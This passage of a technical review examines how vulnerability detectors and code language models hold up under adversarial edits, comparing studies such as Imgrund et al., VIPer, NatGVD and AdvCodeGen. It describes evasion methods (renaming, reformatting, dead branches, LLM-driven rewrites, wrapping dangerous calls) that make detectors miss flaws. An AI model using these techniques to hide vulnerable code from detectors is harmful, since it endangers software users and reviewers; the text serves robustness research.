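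ReGVD is also hard to classify because its node vectors come from a pretrained transformer, whose weaknesses it may inherit. *PLMGH* (2026) tested such hybrids on Devign data with obfuscated names. Robustness depended more on the choice of pretrained model than on the choice of graph network. The F1 score fell about as much for hybrids as for pretrained models alone. With StarCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, the hybrids kept slightly more of their ability to rank vulnerable functions above safe ones than the pretrained models alone did. The tests changed only names, so the graph network might matter more under structural rewrites.

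### A code formatter and a different ranking

Imgrund and colleagues avoided the problem of different datasets by training and testing every model on Big-Vul. In one test, they reformatted the test functions in four common styles. In a second, they removed comments, replaced variable names with random letters and applied a uniform style. In a third, they obfuscated the code by renaming variables and functions, adding unnecessary statements and function definitions, and writing numbers in other forms.

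The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of vulnerable functions and the percentage of safe functions that the model classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%. The "reformatted" column averages the results for the four styles.

| Model | Input | Original | Reformatted | Random variable names | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | Graph | 63.6 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 50.5 |
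| CGIN | Graph | 61.6 | 61.9 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| StackLSTM | Tokens | 62.8 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 50.7 |
| CodeT5+ | Text | 94.6 | 59.1 | 50.7 | 53.6 |
| LineVul | Text | 93.1 | 58.5 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| LineVul, layout removed | Tokens | 65.2 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 60.7 |

Reformatting lowered the two transformers' accuracy by about 35 points, to slightly below that of the graph networks. Imgrund and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the projects in such datasets. Projects have their own coding styles, and some contribute more vulnerable functions than others, so layout can reveal the label. A transformer that reads raw text can learn this shortcut.

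A graph network cannot learn the code's layout if the parser has already discarded it, and neither can a sequence model that reads tokens without line breaks or indentation. StackLSTM, a recurrent network with an extra memory, has no graph and was just as stable as ReVeal under reformatting. In the last row, a parser split the code into tokens and removed the layout before LineVul read it. Reformatting then did not lower LineVul's score, which was slightly higher than ReVeal's. Removing the layout therefore explains this kind of stability better than the graph does.

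Removing layout also lowered LineVul's accuracy on the original functions by 28 points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the text no longer resembled the model's pretraining data. But without layout, LineVul scores close to the models that never used it, which suggests that most of LineVul's advantage over them came from layout.

### How LineVul can look both robust and fragile

If LineVul detects many vulnerable functions by their layout, rewriting one loop will seldom change its prediction, because the rest of the function looks the same. That would explain the 2 percent evasion rate in *NatGVD*, but it would also mean that LineVul resisted the attack by relying on layout rather than the code's logic. A formatter changes the layout of the whole function, so it would remove that cue.

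Unlike the evasion rate, balanced accuracy also falls when the detector flags more safe functions. A hypothetical detector flags 90 of 100 vulnerable functions and 10 of 100 safe ones. After an edit, it flags the same 90 vulnerable functions but 75 of the safe ones. The evasion rate is zero, but balanced accuracy has fallen from 90 to 57.5 percent.

LineVul's loss in balanced accuracy does not show how many of its new errors were false alarms, but at least some edits make it miss flaws. In an example from Imgrund and colleagues, small changes to the layout and constants of a PHP function made LineVul classify it as safe, although the bug was still there.

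ReVeal's results also conflict less than they seem to. Reformatting leaves a program's syntax and dependences unchanged, so ReVeal's stability in that test isn't evidence of how it handles structural rewrites. When obfuscation added statements, its score fell almost to chance. The score can also stay level while individual answers change, and an attacker with 160 versions of a function needs only one that changes the answer in their favor.

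### Which features change a detector's answer

*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Shafiq and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at what detectors have learned. Its framework, VIPer, edits vulnerable code either in ways that keep the flaw, which should leave the prediction unchanged, or in ways that remove it, which should change the prediction from vulnerable to safe.

They trained five detectors on SARD, a collection of mostly small test programs with labelled flaws. ReVeal and LineVul were two of them. DeepWukong is a graph network that classifies code fragments using only their control and data dependences. DeepDFA is a GGNN that works from a summary of a function's data flow. SySeVR replaces many names with symbols, then reads the code as sequences of tokens.

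The table shows the change in percentage points after edits that should make no difference. Precision falls when a detector raises more false alarms relative to correct ones, and recall falls when it misses more flaws.

| Detector | Edit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | Renaming | −67.7 | −0.4 |
| LineVul | Reformatting | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| SySeVR | Renaming | −6.7 | −10.4 |
| SySeVR | Reformatting | 0.0 | 0.0 |
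| DeepWukong | Empty print statement | −3.9 | −0.7 |
| DeepWukong | Branch that never runs | −1.1 | −29.0 |
| ReVeal | Empty print statement | −3.4 | −18.4 |
| ReVeal | Branch that never runs | −3.9 | −21.4 |
| DeepDFA | Empty print statement | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepDFA | Branch that never runs | +0.1 | 0.0 |

LineVul showed the same pattern under renaming as the invented example. It raised many more false alarms but missed almost no additional flaws, so an evasion rate would have shown hardly any weakness. Many test programs in SARD have function names that contain `good` or `bad`, and LineVul may have learned to rely partly on these words.

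Reformatting hardly affected LineVul on SARD, although LineVul's performance collapsed on Big-Vul. Layout is probably a much weaker clue in SARD, where many programs come from the same templates. How sensitive a detector is to a harmless edit thus depends on whether the edited feature happened to predict the label in its training data.

How an edit affects a graph network depends on which edges the network uses. An empty print statement adds nodes but no dependence that DeepWukong uses, and its recall barely changed. ReVeal, which uses all the nodes, lost 18 points of recall. A branch that never runs adds a control dependence, and both networks lost more than 20 points. Neither edit changes the data flow, and neither affected DeepDFA.

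This is good evidence that leaving a type of information out of the input protects a detector from edits to that information. But an attacker could change the data flow instead, and Das and colleagues did not make a harmless edit of that kind.

They suggest that dead branches do damage because a network may have learned to associate conditions that can never be true with safe code. In 326 SARD files, the repaired version of the program contains such a condition. This could explain DeepWukong's result, but it explains ReVeal's less fully. ReVeal also lost recall after the print statement, which adds no condition, and both edits affected it similarly on the Devign data.

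Stability under harmless edits is of little value if a detector's prediction also stays the same when the flaw is removed. After edits that removed the flaw, the five detectors still predicted "vulnerable" about 84 percent of the time. Averaged over the ten types of flaw, the prediction changed for 30 percent of these edits with SySeVR, 28 percent with DeepWukong, 11 percent with DeepDFA, 10 percent with ReVeal and none with LineVul. DeepDFA's low rate makes its near-perfect stability in the earlier table less impressive.

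The tests may exaggerate the problem. The detectors apparently trained on all 366,419 functions in the dataset, so many edited programs were probably close copies of ones they had memorised. But memorisation would itself mean that the detectors had learned to recognise particular functions rather than vulnerabilities.

### A tree and a token sequence on the same data

Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, compare input formats more cleanly, though with older models. They trained two detectors that both used a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network. One took a function's tokens as input, and the other took a vector that code2vec had produced by combining paths from the function's syntax tree. Two more detectors used different networks, and one of these took program slices, which are groups of statements related by control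 or data dependence.

They transformed C programs in eight ways, such as generating strings with function calls, merging several functions into one and splitting one function into several. The table gives the percentages of vulnerable programs missed and safe programs flagged. The "after" columns cover both the original test programs and their rewritten versions.

| Input and network | Missed, before | Missed, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
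|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function tokens, LSTM | 12.0 | 46.3 | 7.3 | 38.7 |
| Syntax-tree paths, LSTM | 12.4 | 45.9 | 7.3 | 37.7 |
| Function tokens, convolutional | 18.8 | 49.9 | 10.5 | 41.6 |
| Slice tokens, recurrent | 9.9 | 68.1 | 7.0 | 19.9 |

The syntax tree gave almost no protection, reducing missed flaws by less than half a point and false alarms by one point. The result covers only one way of encoding a tree, and data-flow edges might still help, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any structural input makes a detector robust.

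The detector that worked from slices missed many more flaws after the rewrites but raised fewer false alarms. Li and colleagues suggest that a slice contains less code than a function, so a change to the vulnerable statements affects a larger part of the input. The detectors also used different networks and vectors, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of slicing.

When the rewrite split blocks of code into new functions, the two LSTM detectors missed about 57 percent of the flaws and flagged about 56 percent of the safe functions, which is worse than random guessing. One possible reason is that splitting a function can separate a dangerous operation from the check that makes it safe. A detector that processes one function at a time then receives the operation or the check but not both, and a better network cannot recover what is missing from its input. Connecting the graphs of functions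 that call each other might help, since the input would then include both.

### Retraining, voting and ignoring parts of the graph

*NatGVD* tested two defences. The first was a majority vote of three graph networks, Devign, ReVeal and ReGVD, on 13,870 rewritten programs that had each fooled at least one of them. Only 16.88 percent fooled the majority, so most of these rewrites did not transfer between the networks.

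The study compares this figure with the separate evasion rates of 33 to 53 percent, but they seem to have different denominators. The rate for the vote appears to be based on individual rewritten programs, whereas the other rates count a function if any version of it evaded detection. An attacker who can try many versions of a function might therefore evade the vote more often than 16.88 percent suggests. Voting also produced 56 percent more false alarms than ReGVD alone.

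The second defence retrained ReGVD on rewritten programs. Of 40 held-out functions, the number that evaded detection fell from 19 (47.5 percent) to 3 (7.5 percent). However, the test used the same rewrites as the training, and Risse and Böhme found that such training often fails to help against other edits.

The extra training data may also have biased the detector. Retraining added about 21,100 vulnerable programs to a training set of 21,854. If 46 percent of the original set was vulnerable, as in Devign as a whole, the share rose to about 73 percent. A network trained on that mixture may simply flag more functions, which would lower the evasion rate even if it analyzed code no better than before. The study gives no false-alarm rate for the retrained model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from this bias.

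CGIN, the second graph network in the test by Imgrund and colleagues, learns to ignore parts of its input. It scores every node and edge and uses the scores to separate the graph into a "causal" part and a "trivial" part. Training then sets three goals:

1. The network should predict the correct label from the causal part.
2. Its prediction from the trivial part should be evenly divided between vulnerable and safe.
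3. It should still predict the correct label when the causal part is combined with the trivial part of another program.

The third goal is a kind of adversarial training inside the network, because it keeps changing the supposedly irrelevant code. Under obfuscation, CGIN lost about 2 points of balanced accuracy, while ReVeal lost 13. Its score fell further, to between 55 and 56 percent, when the researchers also reformatted the obfuscated code or removed unneeded whitespace.

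CGIN resembles Bielik and Vechev's representation refinement but offers a weaker guarantee. It recalculates its scores for each program, so inserted code can change which parts the network treats as relevant. Its accuracy on the original code was also only about 12 points better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Transformers can also benefit from training on more uniform input. When Imgrund and colleagues trained LineVul on code in a single style, it scored about 68 percent on reformatted functions, 10 points more than the ordinary version and better than either graph network. It still relied on other shortcuts, however, and scored only 56 percent when variables had random names.

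### When the graph is wrong

All of these defences rely on the graph describing the program correctly. A text model can process a function that will not compile, but a graph model depends on a parser and a program that extracts the edges. Functions taken from a larger project often lack the definitions a parser needs. The software in *NatGVD* could parse only 81 to 85 percent of the vulnerable functions that the detectors had flagged.

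Even a successful parse can produce an incomplete graph. Das and colleagues note that Joern, the tool they used to build code property graphs, occasionally misses dependences. They used an updated version and removed invalid graphs from their experiment. A deployed detector cannot leave out functions with invalid graphs, and if it treats them as safe, it will miss any flaws they contain.

Hondi, Nwishienyi and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Model Representation Failures in GNN-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, found a more basic defect in GNNSCVulDetector, a graph network from 2020. It checks smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain, for flaws such as reentrancy, where an outside contract can call back and withdraw money again before the first withdrawal has reduced the recorded balance.

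The detector's graph extractor finds variables only by searching for entries on a fixed list of 47 variable expressions, one of which appears twice. Hondi and colleagues wrote four contracts with the same reentrancy flaw but different variable names. Two of the contracts produced graphs with five nodes and three edges, though the edge types differed. The other two produced graphs with only three nodes and one edge, and the software gave no warning that anything was missing.

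Here, renaming removed some of the program graph's edges because the extractor depended on the names. The usual argument that graph models are robust assumes that renaming leaves the edges unchanged, which is true only if the extractor finds the same relations under any name.

In another test, Hondi and colleagues renamed a contract's variables and functions and added dead code, and the extractor produced the same graph. A network gives the same answer for identical graphs, so these edits could not have hidden a flaw that the detector had found in the original. The result would be better described as resistance to evasion than as an evasion attack, the term they use. It also shows that the extractor records little of the program.

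Hondi and colleagues' strongest example is a vulnerable contract that the network labelled safe. The contract's graph lacked the edge from the outside caller to the withdrawal function. The network correctly classified a similar training contract that had this edge, so the missing edge is a plausible cause of the error. But the network also missed about 14 percent of vulnerable contracts in ordinary validation, so this one case is weak evidence of how often missing edges cause errors. Hondi and colleagues leave open how common such failures are in real contracts.

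## Larger language models, reasoning models and program slices

Most of the models discussed so far have fewer than a billion parameters and were trained for a single task. Many programmers now use much larger language models, which they prompt instead of training. Recent studies disagree about whether these larger models are harder to fool. Wu and colleagues found that large prompted models lost less performance than small fine-tuned ones when translating altered code. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) found that the smallest of its fine-tuned models resisted attack best. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked six vulnerability detectors and had its highest success rate, 81.5 percent, against the largest.

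### Translation after behaviour-preserving edits

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. The last three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Claude Sonnet 4 can also do this, but the researchers left that mode off. All six date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

In one test, the models translated 200 programs between Java and Python, before and after edits from the CoTR benchmark. The edits exchange loops, replace expressions, permute parts of the code and rewrite conditions without changing what the program does. The table gives the percentage of translations that passed unit tests, averaged over five styles of prompt, and the share of passing translations lost to the edits.

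| Model | Reasoning | Java to Python, before | After | Lost | Python to Java, before | After | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 89.1 | 83.9 | 5.8 | 79.8 | 75.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 86.2 | 79.6 | 7.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 82.4 | 76.0 | 7.8 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 6.6 |
| o3 | Yes | 88.9 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 82.1 | 74.0 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 85.2 | 73.9 | 13.3 | 79.5 | 71.6 | 10.0 |
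| Qwen3 | Yes | 88.0 | 76.5 | 13.1 | 55.8 | 38.4 | 38.3 |

These losses are small compared with most of the attack success rates in earlier experiments, but nobody searched for the edits that would do the most damage to each model.

Each of the three reasoning models lost more than any of the other three models, in both directions. If reasoning made no difference, a split this clean in a given direction would still happen one time in 20, so six models are too few to settle whether it does. Qwen3 lost 38 percent partly because it often failed to write a bare static method as instructed, and the test software rejected its Java. The other models did not have this problem, so it can't explain why o3 and Gemini lost more than GPT-4o.

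Wu and colleagues compared these results with published figures for four smaller fine-tuned transformers (CodeT5, GraphCodeBERT, PLBART and UniXcoder). The large models lost less performance under every edit. This is the study's best evidence that large models are more robust, because the translations were checked with unit tests. However, the small models' figures come from other papers, and the large models translated only a sample of the programs.

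### Translation of damaged code

The second test used the CodeRobustness benchmark, which covers translation between Java and C#. Two of its edits rebuild the program from its syntax tree, one in breadth-first order and the other in depth-first order. A third changes identifiers in the method's signature, and a fourth deletes a subtree. The table gives BLEU scores and the relative drop calculated from them.

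| Model | Original | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Signature | Subtree deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.5 | 10.2 (−64%) | 8.0 (−72%) | 23.6 (−17%) | 17.3 (−39%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9 | 8.9 (−69%) | 12.1 (−58%) | 25.9 (−10%) | 15.4 (−47%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7 | 7.7 (−61%) | 7.1 (−64%) | 15.8 (−20%) | 12.3 (−38%) |
| o3 | 16.8 | 9.0 (−47%) | 10.9 (−35%) | 11.9 (−29%) | 9.5 (−43%) |
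| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9 | 13.3 (−54%) | 13.0 (−55%) | 23.8 (−18%) | 17.3 (−40%) |
| Qwen3 | 20.2 | 10.9 (−46%) | 12.6 (−38%) | 15.5 (−23%) | 14.9 (−26%) |
| Small fine-tuned models, average | 79.0 | 13.3 (−83%) | 11.7 (−85%) | 71.0 (−10%) | 34.6 (−56%) |

Wu and colleagues conclude that large models are more resilient to three of the four edits, because their BLEU scores fell by a smaller percentage. But the large models started between 17 and 29, while the fine-tuned models started at 79 because they had learned the wording of this dataset's reference translations. After the breadth-first edit, the fine-tuned models still scored as high as the best large model, and after the deletion they scored twice as high. A low starting score also has little room to fall, because almost any two pieces of C# share some brackets and keywords, so BLEU rarely reaches zero.

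The researchers also used CodeBLEU and a character-matching score. The large models lost less on both than on BLEU, especially under the signature edit. This supports the suspicion that BLEU penalises correct translations for their wording.

Wu and colleagues call the CodeRobustness edits "structural" and the CoTR edits "semantic-preserving", but the second group includes the usual example of a structural rewrite, exchanging a `for` loop for a `while` loop. Deleting a subtree removes part of the program, and reading a tree breadth-first scrambles the order of the code. Most of this test therefore uses damaged programs rather than adversarial ones, and, as with CodeAttack, a faithful translation of the edited program can score lower.

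Starting scores also matter for the claim that reasoning models do best under structural changes. On the two scrambling edits, the three reasoning models (o3, Qwen3 and Gemini) lost between 35 and 55 percent of their BLEU, while the others lost between 58 and 72 percent. The low starting scores of o3 and Qwen3 explain part of this difference, but Gemini started level with Claude Sonnet 4 and finished ahead of it on both edits. Perhaps writing out steps helps a model reconstruct scrambled code before translating it. However, the three reasoning models did worse than the others on working programs with exchanged loops and rewritten conditions.

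Wu and colleagues write that architecture matters more than prompt style, but they use "architecture" to mean the choice among their six models. Whether a model reasons depends mainly on how developers train it and how much text it writes before answering, and the same network can run with or without reasoning. Four of the six models are closed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published their designs in enough detail to attribute GPT-4o's stability or Gemini's losses to any part of the network.

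### Prompted models and a fine-tuned detector

In the same study, UniXcoder, a small fine-tuned model, did better than most of the six large models at detecting vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues trained UniXcoder on Big-Vul and gave the large models instructions but no examples. They then edited test functions in six ways, including adding misleading names, safe calls to notoriously dangerous library functions, and safety checks that do not work.

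Before the edits, UniXcoder had an F1 score of about 0.85, and the large models scored between 0.61 and 0.66. The edits lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 percent for UniXcoder, 4.4 percent for GPT-4o, and between 13 and 19 percent for the other five large models. Giving a function a name that suggested the wrong answer was among the most effective edits against both kinds of model.

GPT-4o's first-place ranking is doubtful because gains cancel out losses in the average. Its accuracy on the C++ functions rose by 6.7 percent under four of the edits, which the researchers attribute largely to its poor performance on some of the functions before the edits.

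UniXcoder's result may not show deeper understanding either. Imgrund and colleagues found that a similar transformer, LineVul, relied heavily on code layout in Big-Vul. If UniXcoder learned the same shortcut, a misleading name would affect only some of the features it uses. A prompted model has never trained on Big-Vul's labels, so it must rely on the code and its names.

### Seven fine-tuned models and 198 authors

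Dipongkor and colleagues fine-tuned all their models, which avoided comparing prompted models with fine-tuned ones. Each model had to identify which of 198 people had written a solution to a LeetCode programming problem. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite each program in 28 ways, such as changing the naming style, replacing one type of loop with another, moving code into a new function or removing comments.

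The researchers' checks were stricter than most. Only 47,716 of the 114,016 rewritten programs passed LeetCode's own tests. The researchers then discarded those that lacked the requested edit or contained other changes by GPT-4o, which left 35,498.

The table gives accuracy and attack success rates in percent. The last column uses only programs that all the language models had attributed correctly. PbNN is a syntax-path model based on code2vec.

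| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Attack success | On shared programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66 | 15.7 | 11.0 |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66 | 16.6 | 11.2 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60 | 17.8 | 13.4 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66 | 17.9 | 11.8 |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68 | 25.4 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74 | 28.7 | 19.2 |
| PbNN | not given | 32 | 42.2 | not given |
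| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69 | 56.6 | not given |

Attack success rates rise with model size, but about half of the gap between CodeBERT and DeepSeek-Coder disappears when both are tested on the same programs. DeepSeek-Coder had correctly attributed more of the difficult programs, and those answers were easier to overturn. It also started from higher accuracy. Multiplying a model's initial accuracy by the share of its correct answers that survive gives a rough estimate of its accuracy under attack: 53 percent for DeepSeek-Coder, 49 percent for CodeBERT and 56 percent for ContraBERT_C. By that measure, the larger model is no worse than the small ones as a group.

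Code Llama is the biggest model and by far the most vulnerable, but the researchers lacked the memory to train all of it. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, in this case 0.24 percent of the model. The attacks' high success rate could be due to this partial training, as Dipongkor and colleagues suggest.

UniXcoder's size is also in doubt, because Jung and colleagues list it at 125 million parameters, the same as CodeBERT. If they are right, size can't explain why UniXcoder was more vulnerable than the other small models, and the evidence for an effect of size among fully trained models comes from DeepSeek-Coder alone.

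DeepSeek-Coder is also the only fully trained decoder, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of processing code left to right. In Du and colleagues' earlier tests, a decoder's advantage varied with the dataset.

### Where the models look for an author's style

Dipongkor and colleagues explain the trend by which tokens each model relies on. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction, and added up the scores for each of 14 token categories, such as keywords, comments and operators. The four smallest models relied on many categories. The larger ones relied mainly on a few, especially identifiers for UniXcoder and keywords for Code Llama. An edit that leaves some categories unchanged would then leave a small model with more evidence for its prediction than a large one.

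By the researchers' count, the median edit changes 11 of the 14 categories, which weakens the explanation. It works better for removing comments, which changes only three. The explanation also rests on comparing averages across eight models that differ in many other respects.

Two pairs in the table are better controlled. ContraBERT_C and ContraBERT_G are CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with extra contrastive training. On shared programs, this training lowered the attack's success rate by 2.4 points for CodeBERT and 0.6 points for GraphCodeBERT. The attack included renaming and reordering, which the training had also used, so these gains may not extend to unfamiliar edits.

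The low rates in the table also depend on the attacker not searching for damaging names. When Dipongkor and colleagues used ALERT, which does search for them, it succeeded 72 percent of the time on average against the five smaller language models, compared with 21 percent for GPT-4o's renaming. ALERT only works on models whose base model can fill in hidden tokens, so the researchers could not run it on DeepSeek-Coder or Code Llama. The study therefore doesn't show whether the smaller models would keep their lead against an attack that searches.

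Some of these edits also remove real evidence of who wrote a program, such as naming habits and comments, so it is reasonable for a model to become less certain of the author.

### AdvCodeGen and the rewriting model's own habits

Jung and colleagues fine-tuned six detectors on Big-Vul and Devign. Their system picks an applicable rule from a list of 19 and uses GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the function with it. The rules cover control flow, nesting, names and types, and operators. If the detector still flags the function, the system tries further rewrites, making up to four changes in a row.

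The table compares the evasion rates, in percent, of AdvCodeGen, ALERT and a plain rewrite, in which GPT-4o-mini transforms the code without any rules or instruction to evade a detector. For CodeBERT on Devign, the paper reports both 29.2 and 18.9 percent for AdvCodeGen. The table uses 18.9 because it matches the paper's overall average.

| Detector | Parameters | Big-Vul: ALERT | Plain rewrite | AdvCodeGen | Devign: ALERT | Plain rewrite | AdvCodeGen |
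|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 60 million | 2.8 | 50.0 | 72.3 | 36.9 | 22.9 | 44.2 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 2.5 | 48.4 | 67.8 | 22.2 | 2.9 | 18.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 52.1 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 36.3 |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 2.8 | 49.3 | 72.1 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 27.6 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 2 billion | 1.3 | 49.7 | 65.9 | 15.3 | 28.5 | 60.3 |
| StarCoder2 | 3 billion | 0.7 | 55.6 | 81.5 | 1.9 | 40.4 | 52.9 |

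On Big-Vul there is no clear trend with size, since the detector with 60 million parameters did worse than the one with 2 billion. On Devign, AdvCodeGen fooled the two largest detectors most easily, but both were also poor at detection. StarCoder2 found only 15 percent of the vulnerable functions, and CodeGen2.5 was right 52.6 percent of the time.

The models rank differently under the ALERT attack, where the two large decoders were the hardest to fool on Big-Vul and among the hardest on Devign. But ALERT requires a model trained to fill in hidden tokens, and these decoders were not, so the attack may have been poorly suited to them.

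In the plain rewrite column, GPT-4o-mini was not trying to fool the detectors, yet five of the six missed about half of the vulnerable functions they had found in Big-Vul. Single edits from the list had a similar effect. For example, adding redundant brackets to an expression fooled those five detectors on 50 to 57 percent of Big-Vul functions, but on at most 14 percent of Devign functions. The brackets themselves are unlikely to have caused the high rates on Big-Vul.

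A more likely cause is that GPT-4o-mini regenerates the whole function and may change its layout and comments. Dipongkor and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to remove comments while making other edits, and they discarded those programs. Jung and colleagues checked that the new code could be parsed but describe no check for unrequested changes. In Imgrund and colleagues' experiment, a code formatter alone was enough to mislead LineVul on Big-Vul. Much of AdvCodeGen's success on that dataset may therefore come from reformatting. Running a formatter over the functions before and after the attack would show how much.

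### GraphCodeBERT as the exception

GraphCodeBERT resisted AdvCodeGen far better than the other models did on Big-Vul. Jung and colleagues attribute this to its graph-structured input, which they think protects it from structural changes but makes it vulnerable to renaming.

If that were the whole reason, GraphCodeBERT should have had an advantage on Devign as well, but there it was more vulnerable than CodeBERT and UniXcoder. Layout would explain both results. GraphCodeBERT has to parse a program to find its data flow, and its published preparation code passes on the parser's tokens without comments or line breaks. A detector prepared this way cannot use layout to recognise vulnerable functions in Big-Vul, so a rewriting model cannot fool it by changing the layout.

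GraphCodeBERT's low F1 score also fits this explanation. It scored 42 on Big-Vul, while the other five detectors scored between 74 and 94. LineVul's performance collapsed similarly when Imgrund and colleagues removed its access to layout. The table that reports GraphCodeBERT's F1 score also lists its accuracy as 99.3 percent, but this can't be right if its precision and recall are correct. The other detectors' scores imply that about 5 percent of the test functions were vulnerable. At that rate, GraphCodeBERT's precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 94 percent.

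The rewriting may also have broken some programs. Big-Vul and Devign have no unit tests, so Jung and colleagues tried their rules on 160 short programming exercises, of which 149 still passed their tests after four rewrites. One rule turns `if (c)` into a `switch` that runs the first branch when `c` equals 1. In C, a condition such as `flags & 4` has the value 4 when it is true, so the `switch` would run the wrong branch. The parser would not detect this error, though a careful rewriting model might.

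### Why the studies disagree

The studies of model size make different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones, while the other two studies fine-tuned all their models. A fine-tuned model can learn any feature that happens to predict the label in its dataset, such as layout or an author's comments. An edit then does great damage if it removes that feature and little if it doesn't, which would explain why small fine-tuned models look fragile in one test and robust in another.

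The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. The large models' advantage on damaged code comes mostly from dividing by a low starting score. Their advantage in the unit-tested translations is more convincing because it does not depend mainly on that division. In authorship attribution, testing every model on the same programs reduces the small models' advantage but does not remove it.

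Training may matter more than size or architecture. In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) altered the descriptions, comments and code that models received in completion tasks. In some tests, Llama 3, a general model, was more robust than Code Llama, which has had extra training on code, though both are decoder-only transformers. In the 2026 study of vulnerability detectors built on language models, gradient-guided attacks fooled CodeAstra about twice as often as Llama 3.1 8B, so billions of parameters evidently do not guarantee robustness.

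None of these experiments isolates the effect of model size. That would require comparing models of different sizes from one family, all trained on the same data, fine-tuned in the same way and tested on the same rewritten programs. Adding an encoder and a decoder of equal size to the comparison would also isolate the effect of reading direction.

### State-space and diffusion models

The open models in these comparisons are all transformers, but two other designs can also generate code. A state-space model carries a summary of fixed size from one token to the next, much as a recurrent network does. An inserted line can therefore affect the summary only from that line onwards, but it shares the limited space with everything before it. A diffusion language model starts with hidden or scrambled text and revises many positions at once over several rounds. It can usually use the tokens on both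 sides of each position, as an encoder does.

There is no strong reason to expect either state-space models or transformers to resist renaming, because both still take names as input. Links between the uses of each variable could matter more than the choice between these two designs. Such links probably made DeepTyper more robust than the plain LSTM.

### Program slices

Changing a language model's input is more promising than changing its size. A program slice keeps only the statements that can affect a chosen point in the program. To slice `sumArray` backwards from `return total`, a tool follows the data and control dependences from that line. It keeps the declaration of `total`, the loop and the addition, and drops `int spare = 0;`, which affects none of them.

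LLMxCPG, a vulnerability detector from 2025, uses a code property graph to choose a slice of the program and gives a language model that slice instead of the full code. This does roughly the same job for a text model as representation refinement does for a graph network. If the original and edited programs produce the same slice, the model receives the same input, so the name of the unused variable can't affect its answer.

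Slicing protects only against changes that the slice leaves out. Renaming `total` changes the slice in three places, unless the tool also replaces names with neutral symbols. Exchanging the loop changes it as well. A branch that never runs but contains `total = -1;` stays in the slice, because a tool that follows dependences normally assumes that any branch might run. Das and colleagues' results for DeepWukong, which also works from dependences, fit this pattern. Dead branches lowered its recall far more than empty print statements did.

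A slice can also leave out too much. If the tool misses a dependence, the language model may not receive the length check that makes a copy safe, or the copy itself. If the tool chooses where to start by looking for known function names, a programmer can hide the starting point by wrapping a dangerous call in a function with a new name, much as unfamiliar variable names emptied the smart-contract graphs that Hondi and colleagues examined. A larger language model cannot correct these errors, because the missing code is not in its input.
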